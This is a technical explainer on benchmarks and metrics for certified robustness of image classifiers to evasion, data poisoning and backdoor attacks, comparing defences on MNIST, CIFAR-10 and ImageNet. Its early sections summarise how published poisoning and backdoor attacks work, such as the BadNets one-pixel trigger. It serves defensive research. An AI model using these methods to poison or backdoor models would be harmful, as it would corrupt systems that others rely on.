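# Benchmark Datasets and Evaluation Protocols for Certified Robustness to Poisoning and Evasion

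## What a certified defence promises

Certified robustness is a branch of machine-learning security. Its researchers build classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same if an attacker alters the data by no more than a stated amount. Some proofs cover changes to the input being classified, others cover changes to the training data, and a few cover both. Researchers compare these defences on shared datasets, mostly MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. For example, *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) reports that at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images keep their correct label whichever 13 pixel positions an attacker rewrites, in the training images, the test image or both.

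### Classifiers, data and attacks

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image is represented as an array of numbers. A grey MNIST digit has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 brightness values, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A neural network computes one score per class from the array and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's parameters, which a training algorithm adjusts until the predictions fit the known labels in the training set. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set of labelled examples that were not used in training.

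The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by whether they happen before or after training is complete. An evasion attack leaves the trained model unchanged and alters an input at test time so that the model misclassifies it. NIST describes a case in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs to make a classifier misread the signs.

A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the model trained on it makes mistakes. *MetaPoison* (2020) altered pictures of dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set, and a network trained on the altered set classified one particular, unaltered photograph of a bird as a dog. A few poisoned images may be enough. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) needed one when they adapted an existing network to a new task, and about 50 when they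 trained the whole network. All their poisoned images had correct labels, so a person checking the labels would have found nothing wrong.

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the test input, usually by adding the same trigger to both. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave false labels to MNIST digits with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and added them to the training set. They tried all 90 pairs of true and false labels. In every case, the network gave the false label to more than 99.9% of the test digits with the bright pixel, while its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Checking accuracy on clean test images would therefore not reveal the backdoor.

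### Surviving attacks and proving there are none

An empirical defence is one that has withstood the attacks tried on it. The most successful is adversarial training, in which developers generate attacked images during training and teach the network their correct labels. Such evidence depends on the attacks as much as on the defence. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a failed attack shows only that this attack found no harmful change. NIST recounts how Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting attacked inputs, and how Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 published defences. NIST still counts adversarial training among the few approaches that have held up, but its record so far does not show whether the next attack will fail too.

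A certified defence starts from a threat model, the exact set of changes the attacker is assumed to be able to make, and comes with a proof that covers every change in that set, including those nobody has thought of yet. A certificate is a proved lower bound on the size of change needed to alter one given prediction. The certified radius is the size of change up to which the certificate holds. Depending on the threat model, it may be a number of pixels, a number of training images, or a length.

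The simplest certificate takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs "A" if 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 is positive and "B" otherwise. For the input (3, 4), the expression equals 20, so the output is A. For linear classifiers like this one, Cohen and colleagues give the distance from an input x to the boundary between the classes as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where w holds the weights (here 3 and 4) and b is the constant (here −5). The distance here is 20 / 5 = 4, so no change to the input with Euclidean length below 4 can change the output to B.

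The decision boundaries of a large neural network are too complicated for such a formula. Many certified defences therefore take a vote, either among many models or among many runs of one model on randomly altered copies of the input. Each voting model is called a base classifier. If a proof limits how many votes a change of a given size can alter, a large enough majority certifies that no change of that size can alter the prediction.

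A certified defence guarantees robustness only against attacks within its threat model. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that earlier defences that certify predictions against a few altered pixels in the test image guarantee nothing once the attacker can also alter the training data. A valid certificate for the wrong threat model may be more dangerous than an accurately reported empirical result, because it looks like a proof of safety.

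### One prediction at a time

A certificate applies to a single prediction. For poisoning, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defines it as a lower bound, for each test sample, on the amount of training-set distortion needed to corrupt that sample's classification. This bound, or radius, can be large for one test image and zero for another under the same defence and training set. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the idea to text generators, bounding the number of training examples an attacker must modify to affect a prediction.

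Some earlier work on poisoning offered a different guarantee, which Levine and Feizi call distributional. It gives a lower bound on average accuracy but guarantees nothing about any particular image, and it assumes that the test data and the clean training data come from the same distribution.

A certificate also guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. A classifier can mistake a 7 for a 1 and still have a valid certificate that no change to ten pixels will alter that answer.

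Some certificates, such as those of Levine and Feizi and those of Hammoudeh and Lowd, are deterministic, meaning that the guarantee always holds if the mathematics and the code are right. Others hold with probability 1 − α, where α is a small number that the evaluator picks in advance. Cohen and colleagues need this second kind because their classifier returns the label that a network gives most often when random noise is added to its input. Nobody can compute that frequency exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it from a sample, normally 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The certification budget is the number of random samples drawn to certify one prediction. If the sample does not show which label is most frequent with the required confidence, the procedure abstains.

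Cohen and colleagues usually set α = 0.001, which means the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the classifier is not robust. This chance comes from the random draw, so a stronger attack does not raise it. But it applies to each image separately, so the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 could produce up to ten false certificates on average. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues call their summary figure *approximate* certified accuracy. They also show how to correct it, and find the correction negligible when α is small. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) still follows the procedure closely, with a different formula for the radius.

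### From certificates to a score

Researchers condense thousands of certificates into a few figures. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly when nobody has attacked anything. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certified radius of at least r. For N test inputs with true labels yᵢ, predictions ŷᵢ and certified radii Rᵢ:

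certified accuracy(r) = (number of inputs i with ŷᵢ = yᵢ and Rᵢ ≥ r) / N

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same formula for poisoning, with the number of poisoned examples in place of the radius. The denominator is always the whole test set.

In an invented example with ten test images, the certified radius is measured in pixels. A radius of 5 means that no change to five or fewer pixels can alter the prediction.

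| Image | Prediction | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 12 |
| B | correct | 9 |
| C | correct | 7 |
| D | correct | 7 |
| E | correct | 5 |
| F | correct | 4 |
| G | correct | 2 |
| H | correct | 0 |
| I | wrong | 6 |
| J | wrong | 1 |

Eight predictions out of ten are correct, so clean accuracy is 80%. At radius 1, image H drops out and 70% remain. At radius 3, G is gone as well. Image I never counts, although its radius of 6 is larger than that of E. The full curve falls in steps:

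| Radius r | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5 | 6–7 | 8–9 | 10–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

At radius 0 certified accuracy equals clean accuracy here. With a defence that sometimes abstains the two can differ.

Median certified robustness is the largest radius at which certified accuracy is still at least one half, which is 5 pixels in the example. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead give every misclassified image a robustness of −∞ and take the middle value of the whole list. With an even number of images, the middle falls between two values, here 4 and 5, and the definition by certified accuracy gives the larger. The median depends on how errors are treated. Counting the radii of I and J as if those predictions were correct would give a median of 6, and leaving the two images out would give 7.

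The median does not exist if the classifier is wrong too often. Levine and Feizi ran their poisoning defence on CIFAR-10 with 50 base classifiers and obtained a clean accuracy of 70.16% and a median of nine inserted or deleted training images. With 1,000 base classifiers, clean accuracy fell to 44.52%, so there was no median. The median also does not reflect radii far from the middle. If image A had a radius of 100, the median would still be 5. Papers that report a median should therefore also report the clean accuracy, and preferably the whole curve.

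Certified accuracy against poisoning is also conservative because of how it treats the attacker. Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the full budget separately on each test image, so the poisoned training set that would corrupt one prediction may differ from the set that would corrupt the next. A real attacker usually has to use a single poisoned training set for all test images. Accuracy under such an attack cannot fall below the certified figure and may well be higher.

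### Between the certificate and the attack

A certificate gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest change that would alter a prediction, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. Suppose image F has a certified radius of 4, and someone finds a way to flip its prediction by changing nine pixels. The smallest change that flips the prediction then involves between five and nine pixels. A better proof or a better attack could narrow that range without any change to the classifier.

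The same holds for a whole test set. In the example, certified accuracy at five pixels is 50%. Suppose the best known five-pixel attack flips G and H but fails on F. Accuracy under attack is then 60%, and the true robust accuracy is either 50% or 60%, depending on whether some untried change to F would work. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified defences against evasion, describes attacks as overestimating the true figure and verification as underestimating it.

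A missing certificate can mean either that a harmful change exists or that the method of proof is too loose to rule one out. A method is "sound" if every certificate it issues is valid, and "complete" if a missing certificate always means that a harmful change exists. Li and colleagues explain that complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, which in practice limits it to small networks, and that methods that scale further are less tight.

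Poisoning is harder still, because the proof has to follow the attacker's changes through the entire training run. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) formulates the altered data, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Any solution is a working attack, and the solver's bound on the best solution is a certificate. The certificate is exact when the best attack found matches that bound. On Halfmoons, an artificial dataset with 100 training points, they matched within the one-hour limit only for fewer than six flipped labels, even though the model had just one linear layer. For six or more flips, the certificate was still valid but not exact. For models of practical size, evaluators have to work with a gap of unknown width between the best attack found and the certificate.

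### The choices in an evaluation

The evaluator first sets the threat model, which defines what data the attacker may alter and how to measure the alterations. The dataset comes next, because the same radius can be a trivial change in one dataset and a drastic one in another. The evaluator then picks a defence and its settings, which for a randomised defence include α and the certification budget. Running the defence on the test set gives a prediction and a radius for each image, which the evaluator uses to calculate clean accuracy, the certified accuracy curve and the median radius. Comparing two defences is meaningful only if both were tested under the same threat model and on the same images.

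Attacking the certified classifier is a useful next step. A harmful change inside a certified radius points to a mistake in the proof or the code or, with a randomised defence, to one of the rare failures expected at failure probability α. The last step is to judge whether the threat model resembles anything an attacker could do to the system in use, which cannot be determined from test-set results.

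## What counts as one change: pixels, channels, images and labels

Papers that state a certified radius in "pixels" or "poisoned images" may count these units differently. Altering the same pixel in all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images counts as one change under one published convention and as 100,000 under another.

### Three distances on a test image

For test images, most evaluations use one of three distances. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them on brightness values scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. If the attacker turns an image x into x′, then:

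ℓ0 distance = number of values i for which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ

ℓ2 distance = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

ℓ∞ distance = the largest |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

Four changes to an MNIST digit show how far the three can diverge. All have the same ℓ2 length.

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four pixels by 0.5 each | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 pixels by 0.1 each | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All 784 pixels by 1/28 each | 784 | 1 | 0.036 |

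An ℓ2 certificate with a radius just above 1 covers all four rows. A certificate for ten changed pixels covers only the top two, and an ℓ∞ certificate with radius 0.05 covers only the bottom one. An attacker can also combine these types of change. One perturbation in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) changes a single CIFAR-10 value by 240/255 and each of the other 3,071 values by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Its ℓ2 length is only 0.97, but no pixel count or ℓ∞ bound of useful size would include it, because it changes every value and changes one of them by almost the full range.

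Some papers keep brightness on the scale from 0 to 255, which makes every ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance 255 times as large as on the scale from 0 to 1 and leaves ℓ0 unchanged. Others use the scale from 0 to 1 but write radii as fractions of 255, such as 127/255 for an ℓ2 radius of about 0.5.

All three distances approximate what a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner accept that none of them measures human perception perfectly and decline to say which is best. The mismatch is worst for geometric changes, such as rotating or shifting an image. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover such changes. Shifting a fine checkerboard of 28 by 28 pixels sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The two pictures look alike, but the ℓ2 distance between them is 28, the largest possible at that size.

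### One pixel or three colour values

On MNIST the ℓ0 distance is unambiguous, because each pixel has one value. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixel positions and 3,072 colour values, and the ℓ0 distance can count either. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, count positions, so a difference at one position is one change whether it affects one colour channel or all three. They take this convention from Carlini and Wagner, and note that Papernot and colleagues, who published an early ℓ0 attack, count each channel separately. Carlini and Wagner do not follow this convention when they compare their attack with others that count by channel.

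*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) also treats channels separately. It tests networks by swapping randomly chosen values within CIFAR-10 images, and one network still classifies 63.1% of the images correctly with 26% of the values swapped. If the swapped values fall independently in the three channels, changing 26% of the values affects 1 − 0.74³, or about 59%, of the pixel positions.

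A certificate for r pixel positions also covers any change to r channel values, since r values lie in at most r positions. But an attacker who controls one position can change all three of its channel values, so a certificate for r channel values covers only r/3 positions, rounded down.

The rule affects a comparison that several papers repeat. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) tested their defence on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and treated each photograph as 224 × 224 × 3 separate values. They certified 53.8% of test images against one changed value and 39.4% against two, so the median number of changes certified is 1. In their abstract, Levine and Feizi compare this with their own median of 16 as "16 pixels versus 1 pixel". Only a note to a later table explains that the 1 refers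 to a single channel of a single pixel. The comparison is at least 16 to 1 in channel values, but 16 to 0 in whole pixels because a certificate for one channel value does not cover a change to all three channels of a pixel. Levine and Feizi cite the figures again in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, where they write "one pixel" without the note.

Even the word "pixel" can mean a channel value. Cohen and colleagues explain that, on ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by 255, ten pixels by 80, 100 by 25 or 1,000 by 8. The arithmetic holds only if each "pixel" is one colour value. If one pixel's three channels all change equally, the same radius allows each to change by only 147.

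### Converting one radius into another

Two papers that use different distances may still be comparable if one radius implies another. Take an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, reached a certified accuracy of 63%. An attacker who changes every value by ε produces a change of ℓ2 length ε√3072. The certificate therefore covers all such attacks only while ε stays below

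0.5 / √3072 ≈ 0.0090 ≈ 2.3/255.

That is two levels per value on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The number under the root has to be the number of values. Using the 1,024 pixel positions instead would give 4/255, nearly twice what the certificate proves.

Cullen and colleagues give the general rule. For an input with d values, a certificate with ℓp radius r guarantees an ℓq radius of

r × min( d^(1/q − 1/p), 1 ).

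If q is larger than p, the factor is d^(1/q − 1/p), which is below 1 and shrinks as the image grows. With p = 2 and q = ∞ (where 1/q counts as zero), it is 1/√d, as in the example. If q is smaller than p, the factor is 1 and the radius stays the same. An ℓ∞ certificate of 2.3/255 gives an ℓ2 certificate of 2.3/255, or about 0.009. Converting an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to ℓ∞ and back therefore leaves less than a fiftieth of it. Both conversions are valid, but each gives only the radius that holds in the worst direction, so a converted radius may badly understate how robust the classifier is.

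The loss is worse on larger images. An ImageNet photograph of the usual size has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.33/255. This is less than one brightness level, the smallest change an image file can record. The ℓ2 radius would have to exceed 1.52 to cover a change of one level in every value. Carlini and Wagner made an undefended ImageNet network misclassify images with changes this small, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of their ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, but only 19% at 2.0.

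Image size also complicates comparisons within ℓ2. Enlarging an image from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels turns each pixel into a block of 16, so the same visible change has four times the ℓ2 length. A fixed radius is therefore a weaker guarantee on the larger image. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images remain recognisable under stronger random noise, so a defence that relies on noise can certify larger radii on them. This means such a defence need not fail at high resolution, but equal radii at different resolutions still do not mean equal robustness.

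The formula of Cullen and colleagues does not extend to ℓ0, where 1/q is undefined. But because brightness stays between 0 and 1, changing one value moves an image by at most 1 in ℓ2 distance, and changing r values moves it by at most √r. Lee and colleagues use this to turn ℓ2 certificates into ℓ0 ones. Changing a colour pixel from black to white moves the image by √3, or about 1.73, so a certificate for r colour pixels needs an ℓ2 radius above √(3r). For a single pixel, the nearest radius that Salman and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 is 1.75, where their classifiers certify 24% or 25% of test images, depending on the training data. For 13 pixels, the median that Hammoudeh and Lowd reached by counting pixels directly, the radius would have to exceed 6.24, but the largest in the table of Salman and colleagues is 2.25.

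A pixel certificate is just as weak when converted into ℓ2. If brightness could take any value between 0 and 1, an attacker could change every pixel by an arbitrarily small amount, and the guaranteed ℓ2 radius would be zero. With 256 levels, each changed pixel moves by at least 1/255. An attacker who must change at least 14 pixels therefore needs an ℓ2 change of at least √14/255, so a certificate for 13 pixels covers every ℓ2 change smaller than about 0.015.

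Certifying directly in the intended unit usually gives better results than converting a certificate from another unit. On MNIST digits reduced to black and white, Lee and colleagues obtained an average certified radius of 3.46 pixels with random noise designed for counting pixels, and 2.38 with noise designed for ℓ2 and a converted certificate. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at one changed value was 53.8% with the first method and 37.2% with the second. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) also lists Laplace noise for the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes. Conversion is useful for checking whether two claims are compatible, but it is a poor basis for ranking defences.

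### Units for training data

Attackers can change training data in more ways. They may add or remove whole images, alter existing ones, or flip labels, and they may change a few images heavily or many slightly.

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, a defence that trains separate models on separate parts of the data, Levine and Feizi measure an attack by the symmetric difference between the clean training set T and the poisoned set U. This is the number of labelled images that belong to one set but not the other:

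|T ⊖ U| = |T \ U| + |U \ T|

Suppose T consists of images a, b and c, and the attacker alters c to produce c′, resulting in the set U. One modified image counts as two changes, because c is in T but not in U, and c′ is in U but not in T. A flipped label also counts as two, because the label is part of the item. Modifications are counted this way because a modified image can disturb two models, the one that loses the original and the one that receives the altered copy. The defence's median of nine on CIFAR-10 therefore corresponds to nine inserted images but only four modified ones. On MNIST, its best median of 509 corresponds to 254 modified images.

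For attackers who can only flip labels, Levine and Feizi offer a second version of their defence, which assigns images to models without using the labels. A flipped label then affects one model and counts once, as it does in an earlier defence by Rosenfeld and colleagues. The median on CIFAR-10 rises from nine to 392, but the two figures are not comparable as measures of robustness to poisoning. In the label-only version every model learns from all the training images, so the certificate holds only if the attacker has altered none of them.

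Weber and colleagues used another unit for a defence against small changes to existing images. According to Levine and Feizi, the certificate limits the ℓ2 length of the change across all pixels in the training set. On 13,007 MNIST digits from two classes, the largest reported certificate was 2. Levine and Feizi write this as "2 pixels", but it is a length, and changing four greyscale pixels from black to white is enough to reach it. Spread evenly over the roughly ten million values in that training set, a change of the same length would alter each value by about a sixth of a brightness level.

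Hammoudeh and Lowd treat the training set as a table with one row per image and one column per pixel position, and count the columns in which anything has changed. A position counts once even if it is altered in every training image and the test image. By this measure, a certificate for 25 positions on CIFAR-10 covers up to 1.25 million altered pixels in the training set (25 positions × 50,000 images), but only if the attacker uses the same 25 positions in every image. An attacker who alters one pixel in each of 26 training images, each at a different position, is outside the guarantee.

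The table applies the four conventions to CIFAR-10. Where the result depends on how much the attacker changes a pixel, the table shows the largest possible value. A dash means the threat model excludes the attack, so the certificate gives no guarantee against it.

| Attack on the training set | Symmetric difference | Flipped labels | ℓ2 over all images | Pixel positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one image | 1 | – | – | – |
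| Flip one label | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| Change one pixel in one image | 2 | – | 1.73 | 1 |
| Replace all pixels of one image | 2 | – | 55.4 | 1,024 |
| Change the same pixel in every image | 100,000 | – | 387 | 1 |
| Change every value in every image by 1/255 | 100,000 | – | 48.6 | 1,024 |

No column is stricter than the others in every row. Counting images suits an attacker who can add a few files to a collection, but it is useless against one who alters every image. Counting positions works better when the attacker alters the same few positions in every image, and worse when the attacker adds whole files. The dashes matter as much as the numbers. The one-pixel BadNets trigger counts as one change by position, but the attack also adds mislabelled training images, whereas the main threat model of Hammoudeh and Lowd fixes the number of images and assumes that the attacker doesn't change labels.

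### Pixels as stand-ins for table columns and sensors

The case for counting features comes from tabular data rather than images. In a table with columns for date, longitude and square footage, a Euclidean distance would combine days, degrees and square feet, so the result would depend on the choice of units. Counting the altered columns avoids this. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network in which each column holds one device's readings. An attacker who takes over one device can falsify its column in every row, during training and afterwards, while the other columns stay intact.

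They nevertheless ran half of their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, counting each pixel position as one feature. Images are practical for this because all pixels have the same type and scale, every image in the dataset has the same number of them, and the boundaries between features are clear once the question of colour channels is settled. In tabular data, a column such as "neighbourhood" usually enters a model as a series of zeros and ones, and the evaluator has to decide whether that is one feature or twenty. Images also allow a direct comparison with earlier defences that report their results in pixels.

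Pixels are convenient to count because they are uniform, but that uniformity also makes Euclidean distance meaningful on an image, which removes the main reason for counting. The comparison with sensors is also strained. Whoever controls a sensor controls one column of a table, but when photographs come from many cameras, no single party supplies the pixel in row 7, column 12 of every image. Dirt on the lens would be similar if one camera took all the pictures, as would tampering with the software that processes them. A table column also has the same meaning in every row, while a given pixel may show a wing in one photograph and sky in the next.

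Neighbouring pixels also tend to carry much the same information, so a model that loses a few can often rely on the ones beside them. Hammoudeh and Lowd's defence, which gives each of its models a separate share of the pixels, benefits from this. Spacing each share regularly across the image, instead of drawing it at random, raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST. An orderly division gave no consistent benefit on their two tabular datasets, where columns have no natural order and a lost column may have no substitute.

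It is hard to tell from the published medians how much this inflates results on images. The medians are 13 of 1,024 positions on CIFAR-10 (1.3%) and 12 of 784 on MNIST (1.5%), compared with 4 of 128 features for a table of weather records (3.1%) and 3 of 352 for a table of house prices (0.9%). Results on the tables are not consistently worse, but the tasks differ too much for a clean comparison. For example, a prediction on the weather data counts as correct if it is within 3 °C.

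A single pixel also matters more in some image datasets than in others. Levine and Feizi cite an ℓ0 attack that had to change an average of 8.5 pixels to fool a network on MNIST and 5.9 on CIFAR-10. They suggest that each CIFAR-10 pixel carries more information about the label because the images are complex but low in resolution. Resolution has a larger effect. A sticker that takes up 1% of the image is about 10 pixels in CIFAR-10 and about 500 in ImageNet, so a certificate for 13 pixels would cover the whole sticker in CIFAR-10 but only a small part of it in ImageNet.

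## Which datasets are used and why

A certified score means little unless the reader knows the images behind it. Readers will mostly meet these eight sets.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Classes | Training images | Test images | Usual certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | all kinds |
| MNIST 1/7 | the ones and sevens in MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 2 | 13,007 | 2,163 | flipped labels, small changes to training images |
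| OCTMNIST (part of MedMNIST) | retinal scans | 28 × 28, grey | 4 | 97,477 | 1,000 | poisoning, by bounding the training process |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | all kinds |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 15 × 15 to 250 × 250, colour | 43 | 39,209 | 12,630 | inserted or deleted training images, flipped labels |
| Tiny ImageNet | reduced ImageNet photographs | 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 | evasion, mostly ℓ∞ and deterministic |
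| ImageNette | ten easy ImageNet classes | varies, often cropped to 224 × 224, colour | 10 | 9,469 | 3,925 | stickers on test images, backdoors |
| ImageNet | photographs from the web | varies, usually cropped to 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | evasion, ℓ2 and ℓ0, from random samples |

For Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, the test column gives the number of validation images, because the official test labels are not public. MNIST 1/7, ImageNette and the medical sets are used mainly when computing a certificate on larger data would take too much computation. For example, *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses OCTMNIST to certify fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network.

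### Comparison with earlier papers

Most researchers choose the data that earlier papers used. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences, with and without certificates. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Abad, Krček and colleagues acknowledge that a shared dataset makes results comparable, but they doubt that the results generalise well to harder data.

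Using the same datasets matters because many improvements are too small to detect when papers test on different images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) presents a successor to Deep Partition Aggregation and tests it on the same three datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. At equal clean accuracy, the new method raised the share of certified images by at most 3.05%, 3.87% and 4.77%, respectively.

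A shared dataset also lets researchers compare defences when code is unavailable. Hammoudeh and Lowd could compare their defence with BagCert, a certified defence against adversarial patches whose code has not been released, because BagCert's developers sent them its CIFAR-10 results.

### The cost of certifying

Certifying a prediction can take thousands of times as much computation as making it, because randomised defences run a network on up to 100,000 altered copies of each image. On a desktop computer with one GPU, Hammoudeh and Lowd measured 5.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for randomised ablation, which hides most of the pixels in every copy. The whole test set would take 15 hours. Their own defence runs each of its 115 models once and takes 7.3 milliseconds per image, or 73 seconds for the test set.

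Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 noisy copies of each would take five billion runs of a much larger network, so Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500. A certified accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points on 500 images, compared with one point on 10,000. A lead of two or three points on such a sample may be due to chance, unless the evaluator compared both methods image by image on the same 500 images.

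The proof method also limits which datasets can be used. In the survey by Li and colleagues, complete methods scale to MNIST or CIFAR-10 at most, because their worst-case running time doubles with each additional neuron. Faster deterministic methods, which approximate the network's behavior, scale to Tiny ImageNet. Only methods that combine a classifier's outputs over many altered copies of the input scale to ImageNet.

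### Does training cost keep poisoning certificates off ImageNet?

Certifying robustness to poisoning often requires training many models from scratch. Hammoudeh and Lowd stated in 2024 that existing certified poisoning defences were not evaluated on full ImageNet because training takes so much computation.

The computation needed for training depends on how many images each model trains on. Deep Partition Aggregation assigns every training image to exactly one model, so 50 models together process no more images per pass than one ordinary model. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's defence, every model trains on all the images, though only on a share of the pixels, so 115 models process each image 115 times per pass. Weber and colleagues' defence also repeats the computation for every model, since each trains on a noisy copy of the entire set.

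Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed that Deep Partition Aggregation can handle all 1.28 million ImageNet training images if they are shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. They divided the width of each layer by the square root of the number of models. Computation in most layers grows with the square of the width, so 16 models a quarter as wide together need roughly as much computation per prediction as one full-width model. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours on one GPU, compared with 5.3 hours for the full-width model.

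Accuracy suffered much more than the budget. The single network classified 52.53% of the validation images correctly, compared with 35.92% for a vote among three models and 18.29% for a vote among 16. The next table compares these results with those of Levine and Feizi. Total time is calculated as if one processor trained the models one after another, and the two papers may have used different hardware.

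| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Of these, per class | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 5 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 2 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 23.2% | 44.5% | 5.0 hours |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 18 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 2.2 hours |
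| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 9 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 2.7 hours |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3 | 427,056 | 427 | 32.9% | 35.9% | 3.7 hours |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 16 | 80,073 | 80 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 2.9 hours |

None of these training times is prohibitive. Full-size ImageNet photographs have about 12 times as many pixels as 64 × 64 ones, so training 16 models on them might take a day and a half if time grows in proportion. The number of examples per class that each model receives is a more serious limit. A vote of 3,000 models works on MNIST even when each is trained on two examples of each digit, but the ImageNet models are nearly useless with 80 examples of each class. A certificate from 16 votes also cannot exceed eight inserted or deleted images, and none of the ImageNet ensembles would have a median because their clean accuracy is below one half.

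Wang and Feizi measured clean accuracy and resistance to actual attacks, so their work does not refute Hammoudeh and Lowd's statement. The statement still appears to hold at the end of 2026 for models trained from scratch on full-resolution ImageNet. The computation needed for training explains the gap well only for defences that train every model on every image. For Deep Partition Aggregation, the loss of accuracy explains it better.

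Certificates that follow the training process do not need an ensemble, but they have so far been limited to smaller models. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) takes this approach and acknowledges that ensemble methods scale further. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It calculates how many flipped labels each model can withstand, rather than assuming that one flip can change a model's vote. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was then 219 flips with ten models and 173 with 1,000, counting only correctly classified images.

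This result weakens the case for training hundreds of models, but it does not yet make ImageNet practical to use. It covers only flipped labels, and the exact calculation applies to idealised networks of infinite width. One version also needs a table comparing every training image with every other, which would have 2.5 billion entries for an undivided CIFAR-10 and 1.6 trillion for ImageNet. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore ran that version without partitions only on MNIST 1/7. Their other experiments again used MNIST and CIFAR-10.

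### What each dataset can show

MNIST is so easy that reasonable defences perform about equally well until the attacker may change a lot. For example, Hammoudeh and Lowd compared random and regular spacing of each model's pixels. With 25 models on MNIST, certified accuracy at one pixel was 93.6% with random spacing and 94.1% with regular spacing, a negligible difference, but at eight pixels it was 57.5% and 66.4%. On CIFAR-10, the gap was already four points at one pixel (72.1% and 76.1%) and grew to 10.5 points at eight. Testing only small radii on MNIST would therefore have suggested that how the pixels are divided hardly matters.

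A defence's gain from extra information may also not show up on MNIST. Levine and Feizi compared Deep Partition Aggregation with its label-only version, in which every model has access to all the images. Switching to the label-only version changed clean accuracy from 95.85% to 95.62% on MNIST with 1,200 models, and from 70.16% to 90.89% on CIFAR-10 with 50 models.

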